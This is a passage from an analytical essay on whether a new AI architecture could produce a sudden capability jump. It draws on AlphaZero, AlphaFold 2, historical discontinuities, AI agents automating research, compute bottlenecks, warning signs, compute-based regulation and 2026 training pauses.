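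AlphaGo Zero showed that a program can master a very difficult game without human examples. It is much weaker evidence that programs can do without accumulated human knowledge in general, because the rules of Go let it generate every possible next position, simulate the results of its moves and score each finished game without error. Most fields have no such rules. Someone learning to run a company, for example, has to get much of the missing information from experience or other people.

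### AlphaZero and the slow rise of chess programs

AlphaZero soon gave Yudkowsky's side better evidence of generality. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues used the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games, but trained a separate copy for each, starting with random play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading chess program, after four hours of training and the leading shogi (Japanese chess) program after two.

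AlphaZero's training was also short because it used many chips. It generated its practice games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs, so the first four hours of chess training took 20,000 chip-hours. The machine it used in matches had four TPUs and would have needed about seven months to generate the same games. Each first-generation chip could do at most about 9 × 10¹³ low-precision operations a second, so generating games for the full nine-hour chess run took no more than 1.5 × 10²² operations, about a twentieth of GPT-3's training compute.

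AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Counting each draw as half a win, it scored 57%, a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Frequent draws narrow the rating gaps between strong chess programs, but this lead was still far smaller than AlphaGo's over Crazy Stone. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* reports that critics had objected to the conditions of an earlier match, including Stockfish's memory settings and the limit of one minute a move. The published match allowed three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move, and AlphaZero also won extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong library of openings.

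Chess programs had already been improving for decades. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and later programs moved steadily further beyond human level. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the forum author hippke tested how much of that improvement came from software. He ran 10,000 simulated matches between Stockfish 8 and versions of itself limited to searching fewer positions, to show how it would play on older computers. He also included older programs for calibration.

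The results suggest that Stockfish 8 would match Deep Blue on a 486 personal computer from 1994. At equal strength, modern software needed about a hundredth of the compute of older software. The estimated error in the hardware comparison is under 50%, which is small next to a hundredfold difference. However, the comparison kept memory constant, and very old machines may not have had that much.

There was therefore a compute overhang in chess before Deep Blue's match. A cheap computer could have beaten the world champion with the right program. But chess programmers took about two decades to find the improvements, and a hundredfold gain over that time is only about 26% a year. Developing a program can also require far more computing power than running it. Programmers tuned Stockfish by playing huge numbers of test games on much faster computers, which nobody could have done on a 486.

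A neural-network program would have made poor use of that old hardware. hippke found that neural-network programs lose strength faster than classical programs on slow computers and are harder to adapt to old machines. The size of an overhang therefore depends on which new method someone finds.

### AlphaFold and AlphaFold 2

Proteins are chains of small molecules called amino acids, and each chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, researchers in a competition called CASP have tried to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published.

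CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. The judges line up the predicted and measured shapes, calculate the percentage of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions, and average the four percentages. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. The table shows the best group's median score on the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template. DeepMind published these results with its 2020 announcement of AlphaFold 2.

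| Year | Best median score on the hardest proteins | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 40 | Academic groups |
| 2018 | About 59 | AlphaFold |
| 2020 | 87 | AlphaFold 2 |

In the decade before 2018, the best scores were about 40 or lower. AlphaFold broke that trend at the 2018 competition, but academic groups also improved, and the next-best ones scored about 52. They all built on the discovery that when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often occurs together with a mutation in the other, so comparing the sequences of related proteins gives clues to the shape. AlphaFold used a convolutional network to predict distances between pairs of amino acids from these clues, and a separate program then looked for a shape that fitted those distances.

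DeepMind largely replaced this design for AlphaFold 2. The new network used attention to exchange information repeatedly between the related sequences and a table of amino-acid pairs, then predicted the positions of the atoms directly. In 2020, its median score over all proteins was 92.4. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper and colleagues, Nature, 2021) reports a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, compared with 2.8 for the next-best method. When the researchers removed parts of the system one at a time, they found that many of them contributed to its accuracy.

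The training run was small. It took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, or 64 chips, each capable of about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At 40% utilisation, that is

64 × 1.2 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 950,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ FLOP

Training AlphaFold 2 took about one hundredth of the compute used to train GPT-3 earlier the same year. Many organizations therefore had enough chips to train it, but they lacked its architecture and DeepMind's experience with the first AlphaFold. DeepMind had worked on protein structure prediction since 2016, and those four years of experiments must have taken far more compute than the final training run.

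Public data mattered at least as much to AlphaFold 2 as its architecture. Laboratories had spent decades measuring the roughly 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, and no architecture could have learned to predict protein shapes this well in 2020 without those measurements. Biologists had also collected far more protein sequences than structures. DeepMind had the network predict structures for about 350,000 additional sequences, then trained it further on its most confident predictions.

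AlphaFold 2 is probably the best historical example of a large and useful advance that came from running a new architecture on chips that were already installed. DeepMind had shown the field a weaker predecessor two years earlier, which gave researchers a reason to expect rapid progress, although few expected scores this high by 2020.

### How rare large jumps are

Comparing these cases with other technologies is one way to judge whether they are typical. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examines 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. It measures a jump in years of progress at the previous rate. In its example, a technology that improves by two units a year was at 600 units five years ago. If a new invention reaches 800, the gain equals 100 years of progress. Since only five years have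 passed, the jump is 95 years.

The researchers found ten events that clearly put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. On average, each trend had one such jump per thousand years. This rate may overstate how common the jumps are, because the researchers started with about ninety suggested technologies and mostly investigated those likely to have jumped (AI Impacts, 2019). Chess ratings never jumped more than ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. Image recognition didn't either when AlexNet appeared, although the trend before it covers only two years.

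AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concludes that large jumps are rare in general, then considers whether AGI might be an exception. It treats the first appearance of an ability separately. Going from nothing to something would count as infinitely many years of progress, and this happens once for every measure that starts at zero. The jump Byrnes predicts could partly be a first appearance if the new paradigm can do things no earlier AI could.

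The base rate is less reassuring than it looks, because the trend in AI is so steep. At 15-fold growth in effective compute a year, even a ten-year jump would require a gain of

15¹⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹¹

The hundredfold gain discussed at the start equals only 1.7 years of progress, which is too small for the study to count as a jump but could still be dangerous. The study therefore gives good evidence that century-long jumps are rare, but very little evidence about jumps of one to three years in a field that moves this fast.

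The size of a jump also depends on which earlier trend it is compared with. If the best CASP scores had been rising one point a year before 2018, AlphaFold's gain of about 19 points in two years would have put them about 17 years ahead of the trend. AlphaFold 2 brought a larger gain, about 28 points over the next two years, but this was only about one year ahead if the trend is taken to be the 9.5 points a year gained from 2016 to 2018. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* notes that AI Impacts had singled out Go ratings, adjusted for hardware, as particularly important to check, but Go is not among the 38 trends in the 2020 results.

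Some jumps appear only because people measure the wrong thing. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes how aircraft became faster over many years but set no record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles. The first nonstop crossing, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. A new AI method could likewise improve for years without affecting results on the usual tests until it gained one missing ability. Its researchers would have seen the earlier progress, as aircraft engineers did, but the change would look sudden to everyone else.

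Nuclear weapons are different because they used a new source of energy. Over roughly a thousand years, chemical explosives improved from about half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its power. An early atomic bomb was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. Grace also mentions the enormous investment in the Manhattan Project. A new learning algorithm could get a similar jump from existing chips only if current methods are very inefficient.

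### What general AI shares with these cases

The DeepMind systems show that a new method can produce a large jump in capability on existing chips, but they had advantages that may not be available for general AI.

| Condition | Go and chess | Protein structure | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear score | The result of the game | Distance from the measured shape | Available for mathematics and much programming, but not for most work |
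| Practice or data | A perfect simulator | Decades of public measurements | Plenty of text, but few accurate simulators of the world |
| Range of tasks | One game per trained system | One kind of prediction | Nearly all intellectual work |
| Enough chips for training | Yes | Yes, easily | Probably, at a large lab |
| Earlier investment | Little in Go, decades of work on chess programs | Decades of academic work | Very large, but perhaps in the wrong paradigm |
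| Weaker versions | Several, with results published | The first AlphaFold | The main point in dispute |

A clear score speeds up both training and research. AlphaGo Zero's developers could test every new version in 400 games and know within hours whether it was better. A company can test a new architecture on mathematics or programming almost as easily, but testing whether an AI can run a business well for a year takes much longer. If a new architecture causes a jump, the jump is therefore most likely to appear first in mathematics and programming.

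Low earlier investment also contributed to the jump in Go. Before DeepMind, the leading Go programs ran on a few dozen processors at most and used much simpler methods of judging positions, so a well-funded group could make easy improvements. AlphaZero's narrower win in chess, which programmers had worked on for much longer, fits this explanation. Language models get far more money, so a similar neglected opportunity is less likely there, but an unfashionable paradigm could still offer one.

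The lack of a simulator is the biggest difference for a system that learns from scratch. AlphaGo Zero could play 4.9 million games in three days because a game of Go takes place entirely inside a computer, whereas customers take time to respond and laboratory experiments take time to run. Unlike AlphaZero and AlphaFold 2, a system built on Byrnes's new paradigm would therefore have to learn from far less experience, as people do.

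## Whether AI researchers would shorten the path to scale

Developing a new architecture and taking it to a full-scale training run requires a lot of human work, such as coming up with the idea, writing fast code and interpreting each test before starting the next. If AI systems could do this work, years of engineering might shrink to months or weeks. By late 2026 they could do parts of it and had designed small architectural improvements themselves.

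### Architectures designed by AI agents

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a group of language-model agents that propose a variation on linear attention, write its code, train it and study the result before choosing the next one. The search started from DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design. The agents trained 1,773 variations with 20 million parameters each, and 1,350 of these passed a first comparison with DeltaNet. The researchers retrained about 150 at 340 million parameters, and 105 beat DeltaNet. They then trained five of them at 1.3 billion parameters, and the best raised the average score on 14 tests from 51.0% to 52.0%.

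Chance may account for part of that gain. Gated DeltaNet, a later human design that other researchers have adopted as an improvement, scored 0.6 points below the original DeltaNet in the same comparison. The five designs gained an average of only 0.3 points on six tests that the agents hadn't used during the search. These results don't support the claim in an early version of the paper that the work was an "AlphaGo moment" for architecture discovery. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 successes, so it probably describes the same search rather than a replication.

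Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, used a much stronger model and far fewer attempts. They gave 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and let them make 80 proposals. The agents trained 63 of these at 150 million parameters and tested them against a baseline called Gated DeltaNet-2.

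The baseline keeps its running summary in a table of numbers. The winning design adds a single list of numbers that contributes the same information to every query. When the list and the table together make a wrong prediction, the program corrects the list first and then adjusts the table to fit the remaining error. Four agents developed this idea in turn. One tried correcting the table first, which made reasoning and retrieval worse, so the next agent reversed the order.

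At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design lowered the error in predicting Wikipedia text by about 0.7%. If error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.05, this is equivalent to saving about 14% of the compute, or to two and a half weeks of progress at the ordinary rate of 15-fold a year. Its advantage at finding facts hidden in long texts shrank from 4 percentage points in the small models to 0.4 in the larger ones.

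Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent tried about 700 changes to a small model's training code to speed up training. Twenty of the changes were kept, and together they cut the time needed to reach GPT-2's level by 11%.

| Search | Baseline | Gain | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | DeltaNet | 1 percentage point on 14 tests | 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens |
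| Liu and colleagues | Gated DeltaNet-2 | About 0.7% lower error | 1.3 billion parameters, 87 billion tokens |
| Karpathy's agent | Its own starting code | 11% less training time | A model twice as deep as the one it tuned |

These gains are about as large as those from a typical successful modification designed by humans. The largest test used roughly 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a 700,000th of the compute used in the largest known training run, so nobody knows whether the gains hold at larger scales.

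The rules of both architecture searches also make a radical discovery unlikely. ASI-Arch stopped any run that trained at less than half the baseline's speed, and Liu and colleagues rejected designs that took more than 1.2 times as long per step. An unfamiliar architecture whose first implementation ran 20 times too slowly would have failed both checks, even if it needed very few operations. The agents also stayed within one well-studied family of designs, and about half of ASI-Arch's ideas came from a library of human papers.

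On the other hand, the searches were cheap. ASI-Arch used about 20,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $30,000 to $60,000 at the rental prices used earlier. A leading lab could pay for thousands of such searches, with larger models and looser rules, and might not publish the results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their research AI does. Both compile them from internal records, which outsiders can't easily check.

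In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

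OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varies greatly with the kind of work. All the figures in the table come from the update, some of them through two news reports, the Russian *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

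| Work | Share that agents complete on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

Agents do worst at several tasks that a new architecture would require, such as building practice environments and writing software to run the model. These rates also come from work on architectures that OpenAI's engineers know well enough to correct the agents' mistakes. The rates may rise quickly, though OpenAI warns that they depend partly on which tasks its staff choose to give the agents.

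Agents have contributed less to the ideas. OpenAI's post-training and safety researchers said people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Russian report. Researchers working on pretraining, the stage where a new architecture would matter most, said they had developed some ideas jointly with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.

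Anthropic rates AI's role in its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human in the loop. At AL4, or "leads", AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company's Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none of the work had reached AL5. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its July records, had Claude investigate how staff did them, and had a separate Claude model rate Claude's role in each.

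METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that a staff survey about AI's help with research provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions (METR, 2026). METR also thought the report had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it.

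### More activity, slightly faster progress

If agents were already multiplying the speed of research, models should be improving much faster than before. On OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is about 17% faster, while the work agents did per researcher rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 agent-workdays a day. The comparison is crude because improvements may be getting harder to find and agents' work may take months to reach a finished model.

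OpenAI has also published how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. The blogger thezvi, in the November 2026 commentary *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the data as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Agents became much more useful over the same months, but larger training runs or better data could also explain the improvement. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI trends, suspects that this pattern is partly a measurement error.

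In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasts of rapid automation rely on benchmark tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and that real research is messier. He finds that the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted.

### How much of the schedule agents could remove

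The speed of a project depends on the work agents can't do as well as the work they can. If they speed up a fraction f of the work by a factor of s, the whole project speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If agents did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would go only 1.35 times as fast. Finishing a year of engineering in two weeks would require leaving people no more than 4% of the work. Agents also help with tasks they don't lead, so Anthropic's actual speedup could be higher than 1.35, but this arithmetic shows why getting from years to weeks requires nearly complete automation.

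Agents could still save a lot of time on the ladder of test runs described earlier. That schedule included a month of analysis and repair after each of the four smaller runs, and one restart of the last run. The table shows the total time if agents shorten each of those months to a week or eliminate them.

| Analysis after each step | On 200,000 H100s | On all of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A month | Almost 8 months | 4.5 months |
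| A week | 4.7 months | 6 weeks |
| None | 3.8 months | 16 days |

On the smaller cluster, the chips soon become the limit, so even perfect agents only halve the time. On Colossus 2, agents that cut each month to a week make the whole process three times as fast. Automated research and a large stock of chips therefore reinforce each other, because each removes a delay that the other can't.

### Whether compute would hold the researchers back

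Automated researchers still have to test their ideas, and they need chips to do it. If the tests must be large, a thousand times as many researchers might achieve little more than the present number. Economists describe this with a production function that combines research compute, K, and research labour, L:

R = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here R is research output, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The equal weights are only for illustration. The table shows how much output rises when labour grows and compute stays the same.

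| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the inputs need each other) | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 3.2-fold | 32-fold |
| 2 (one can replace the other) | 4.3-fold | 266-fold |

Without more compute, output has a fixed limit when σ is below 1 and no limit when σ is above 1. The value of σ could therefore determine whether automated research leads to explosive progress or stalls.

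Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their model, compute and labour are substitutes, but in a version that allows for the growing size of leading AI models, they are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

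The versions differ in what they count as an experiment. Suppose a lab's compute and its largest training runs both grow a hundredfold. In the basic version, the lab has a hundred times more compute for research, but it can't run any more full-sized experiments than before. As compute has become cheaper, labs have bought much more of it per researcher, which looks like substituting compute for people. Full-sized experiments have become more expensive and labs have kept paying for them, which suggests that labs can't replace them with more people. Spending data from four companies isn't enough to determine which version is right, because that depends on how well small experiments predict large ones.

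How much AI researchers speed up work on a new architecture may change as the work proceeds. Agents can use small models to search for ideas, a stage where labour matters more, but adding more agents won't help confirm an advantage that appears only in larger runs.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, adds other possible bottlenecks: human labour, if agents can do only some parts of research; the chips that run the agents; the compute for training the final model; and the supply of data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI labour can replace human labour, but deliberately leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so favourable results wouldn't show that a lab could do without more chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic expects available compute to determine the pace of progress almost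 entirely once models can fully improve themselves.

In a survey of 101 OpenAI research staff, the median respondent would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep advanced coding agents for three months. A team that made this trade would need 43% more compute to get back to where it started. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, and at that rate it grows by 43% in about four months. People's guesses about hypothetical trades aren't very reliable, but these suggest that the agents of 2026 are worth a moderate amount of extra compute and are far from replacing it.

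The agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at public prices, enough to rent 33 to 67 H100s around the clock.

Compute is a weaker bottleneck when there is an overhang. A lab with hundreds of thousands of research chips can run many medium-sized tests at once, and a far more efficient architecture would reduce the compute needed for useful tests. Under Byrnes's assumptions, where a complete training run needs ten H100s, the bottleneck almost disappears. It would return if the lab wanted to train the new architecture at the largest possible size.

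### How automation changes the two forecasts

Automation weakens the argument that engineering will delay a new architecture. Past delays of three to eight years reflect how long people took to notice a good idea, write its software and fix its faults. Agents that monitor training runs and test many settings at once could shorten this work considerably, and agents' success rate on short research tasks doubled in seven months. Someone who expects a delay of several years now needs a reason to think that agents will stop improving or that large experiments will continue to limit the pace.

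The same agents make Byrnes's basement forecast less likely in its original form, where superintelligence arrives in a world much like today's. Agents that could turn an unfamiliar architecture into a full-scale system within weeks would have to be excellent engineers, so companies would already be using them for many other tasks. The new system might still be far more capable than those agents, but it would appear in an economy that already relied on powerful AI, and developers could use that AI to study it.

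A small group could rent agents too. Five people using them as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $3 million over 250 working days, which a start-up could afford. If agents did nine-tenths of the 30 person-years at the top of Byrnes's range, those five people could do the rest in about seven months, whereas doing all of it themselves would take six years. But automation would probably help large labs more, because they have more agents, more chips for testing and models they haven't released.

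Even if language models remain research tools, as Byrnes expects, and a person invents the new architecture, the models would still shorten the work that follows by writing kernels and running tests.

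## What warning there would be, and whether delay makes a jump larger

As AI agents do more of the engineering, outsiders have less time to notice a new architecture. Agents using all of Colossus 2 could shorten the series of test runs described earlier from months to as little as 16 days. Some people have proposed holding AI back because there could be so little warning. Others argue that this would let chips accumulate and make the eventual jump larger.

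### Signs before a full-scale run

Several things could reveal a jump in advance, but only the developer could see the most informative ones.

| Sign | Who would see it | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| An unusually steep scaling curve in small runs | The team doing the tests | Secrecy, since the tests need few chips |
| Published papers and code | Anyone who reads them | Secrecy, or results that look too weak to interest anyone |
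| Intermediate training runs | The lab's staff and any evaluators it admits | A lab that skips steps or finishes them in days |
| Hiring and orders for chips | Suppliers, competitors and analysts | A lab that already has enough people and chips |
| Weak early products | Customers and the public | A lab that releases nothing until the system is much stronger |

The scaling curve would probably be the earliest sign. In the example used earlier, a new architecture's gain over the transformer grows from twofold at 10²⁰ FLOP to ninefold at 10²². A team with 100 H100s could do the larger run in about three days and see this growth. Nobody else would notice, because 100 chips are a tiny part of a large company's fleet.

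Papers reach more people, but readers can take years to recognize a paper's importance, as they did with convolutional networks and the transformer. A lab may also keep its architecture secret, as the leading American companies now do.

Intermediate runs offer the best chance to study a weaker version of the system. In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that governments should have insight into training runs above a certain size, and that independent review before training might become important. Such a review would have to be quick, because a run with a tenth of the compute of the largest known one takes a week on 200,000 H100s.

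In an overhang, chip orders give little warning because the developer already has the chips. Products are also an uncertain sign. Byrnes expects no products from the new method before superintelligence. If developers combine the method with language models, as Greenblatt expects, customers will see better products early but may not know whether a new architecture, better data or more compute is responsible.

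Under Byrnes's assumptions, a team needs ten H100s and a few weeks, so published papers may be the only warning of a jump. If the jump happened at a large lab, the lab's own staff would probably have months of notice, unless agents did nearly all the analysis.

### How well small runs predict large ones

Small training runs give useful warning only if they show what a larger model will be able to do. They are a good guide to how well a larger model will predict text. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final error on this task from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. A ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which 100 H100s could do in 14 hours.

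OpenAI had trained all these models with the same method. Developers of a new architecture would not yet know how to adjust its settings as models get larger, so their first curves would be less reliable. A small mistake in the predicted error would also become a much larger one when they converted that prediction into compute.

Particular abilities are harder to predict. OpenAI used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to estimate how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, but only for some of the problems in the set. In another test, models had to judge whether a bet had been sensible, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

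Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed earlier studies and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the scaling pattern. Epoch AI, in *AI in 2030*, expects more compute to keep bringing new capabilities, and considers a task easier to forecast once models have begun to make substantial progress on it. Forecasters have no performance trend to extrapolate for an ability that no model yet has.

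### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In 2022, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* drew attention to tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a task has k steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the steps are independent, the average score is

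score = p^k

| Success at each step | Score on a 10-step task | Score on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% |

A model's success rate on each step of a long task can rise smoothly while its score on the whole task stays near zero and then rises sharply. Giving partial credit makes the steady improvement visible.

This explains many sudden jumps but doesn't make them harmless. Breaking into a computer network may require every step to work, so the victims would still experience a sudden change. A developer could see the change coming by measuring each step separately, but only if someone had thought to test for hacking ability.

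Chance can also make progress look sudden. *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025) finds that when models of the same size are trained from different random starting points, some can learn a skill while others don't. The proportion that learn it may rise smoothly with size, but someone who trains only one model of each size can see a sudden jump. Developers rarely repeat their largest runs, so they would have trouble telling whether a jump was due to chance.

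By 2026, the uncertainty extended to reinforcement learning, which supplies many of the newest abilities. Forethought reports that small models plateau at a much lower level than large ones under this training. It also knows of no public proposal for measuring how well the training carries over to unfamiliar tasks, which is probably its most important effect. Text prediction may also be a poor guide to these abilities. On one reading of OpenAI's 2026 figures, GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, although it could do much more.

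A developer can expect good warning that a new architecture will predict text better, but much less warning about which dangerous abilities will follow.

### Rules triggered by training compute

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. These thresholds work only if dangerous models need a lot of compute, and a very efficient architecture would let developers train such models with much less.

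With a 100-fold gain, a developer could match the largest known training run using 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the European threshold. Byrnes's method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP, one five-hundredth of the threshold. European regulators can also designate a model because of its abilities, but only after someone finds out what it can do.

Lower compute thresholds would catch more efficient models but would require much more monitoring. Epoch AI counts only notable models and warns that the total number of published models above a threshold such as 10²³ FLOP could easily be four times its projections. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* notes that training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP are much easier to monitor than all those above 10²⁰, and that any fixed threshold becomes harder to enforce as computing power spreads.

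### Altman's argument for starting early

If warning is unreliable, gradual progress becomes more valuable. OpenAI's 2023 essay argued that gradual progress gives people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea of an overhang to argue for building AGI soon. He wrote that shorter timelines would probably lead to a slower takeoff because of "less of a compute overhang", according to Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*.

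Readers in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* disagreed about what this meant. One took it to mean that if developers paused work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might then run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Another pointed out that developers in 2023 could still greatly increase the compute they used, so there would also be a large overhang if AGI arrived soon.

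The second reader also separated two kinds of delay. AGI might take ten years because researchers work on it steadily for that long, or because they stop for ten years and then build it almost immediately. Altman's argument is much stronger against the second kind, where people have no weaker systems to learn from along the way.

In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the argument, partly because of the threshold effects described earlier. They add that nobody knows how to make AI systems reliably care about what their developers want, and that producing smarter systems as fast as possible won't solve this. They expect a solution to require steps that people must do one after another. Altman argued instead in his essay that safety and capability research often have to advance together, and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

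Yudkowsky and Soares also call Altman's argument a hollow excuse, because he later pushed to build far more computing hardware. That push is good evidence that he did not consistently try to limit the overhang, but it doesn't show whether his argument is correct.

### The search for overhangs in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* found no good example of a technology that caught up quickly after something external had stopped it while its main input kept improving. The search covered several hundred graphs, drawn from a database with 135 entries and the 21 case studies of an earlier investigation into discontinuous progress. If delay usually made the next jump larger, other technologies should have shown this pattern after an interruption.

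The closest example was the land speed record. Nobody broke the record between 1939 and 1947, and it did not rise much until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but these became widely available to private buyers only after 1958. Jet-powered cars then raised the record very quickly for two years, though not quite to the level its earlier trend would have predicted. Few people had much money or reason to build such cars, so people might have adopted the engine sooner for a more valuable technology.

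Progress in optical cables paused and then caught up rapidly for technical reasons. Most new generations of cable needed one major design change, but one generation needed three at once, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement. AI Impacts excludes this case from its search because no policy caused the pause, but the case resembles a new architecture that works only once several parts are in place. The search is therefore better evidence about pauses caused by policy than about architectural jumps.

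AI Impacts gives several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and temporary restrictions often become permanent. Investors and researchers leave a field they expect to remain restricted. If the technology accounted for much of the demand for its main input, a pause also slows improvement in that input.

One reader of the AI Impacts article objected that AI may be different because its bottleneck is compute, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause. If that is right, the history of technologies limited mainly by their own research is weak evidence about AI.

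### What a pause would do to the stock of chips

*Cruxes for overhang* examines the case most likely to create an overhang, a rule that limits training compute. Progress would speed up later only if the rule ended suddenly or developers evaded it, and if they could then catch up to where they would have been without it. Full catch-up is unlikely, because a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP goes better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ FLOP a year earlier. A pause would also reduce the money, researchers and data that AI products bring in. AI Impacts suggests replacing a fixed limit with one that rises gradually, or with safety tests of large runs, so that the restriction doesn't end all at once.

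Whether chips would keep accumulating depends on who buys them. In the LessWrong discussion *Against argument from overhang risk*, one participant argued that the inputs to AI progress depend on demand from the leading labs. Another replied that Nvidia had built its business on video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep growing. If a pause covers only the largest training runs, the figures on chip use support the second view, because those runs take a small share of the world's AI compute.

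The pauses of 2026 were too short and narrow to show whether delay makes a jump larger. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week halt to the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, OpenAI said it would stop all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

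These pauses applied to particular work and models, not to buying chips or building data centers. At two- to threefold growth a year, the world's stock of chips grows 3% to 4% in two weeks, so the August halt added very little to any overhang. It may have freed some chips for other research.

Governments that pause large training runs could also restrict chip production, new chip factories or new data centers. This would stop the overhang from growing, but chips already installed would remain available unless governments restricted or removed them too.

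### AI 2040 and the growing fleet

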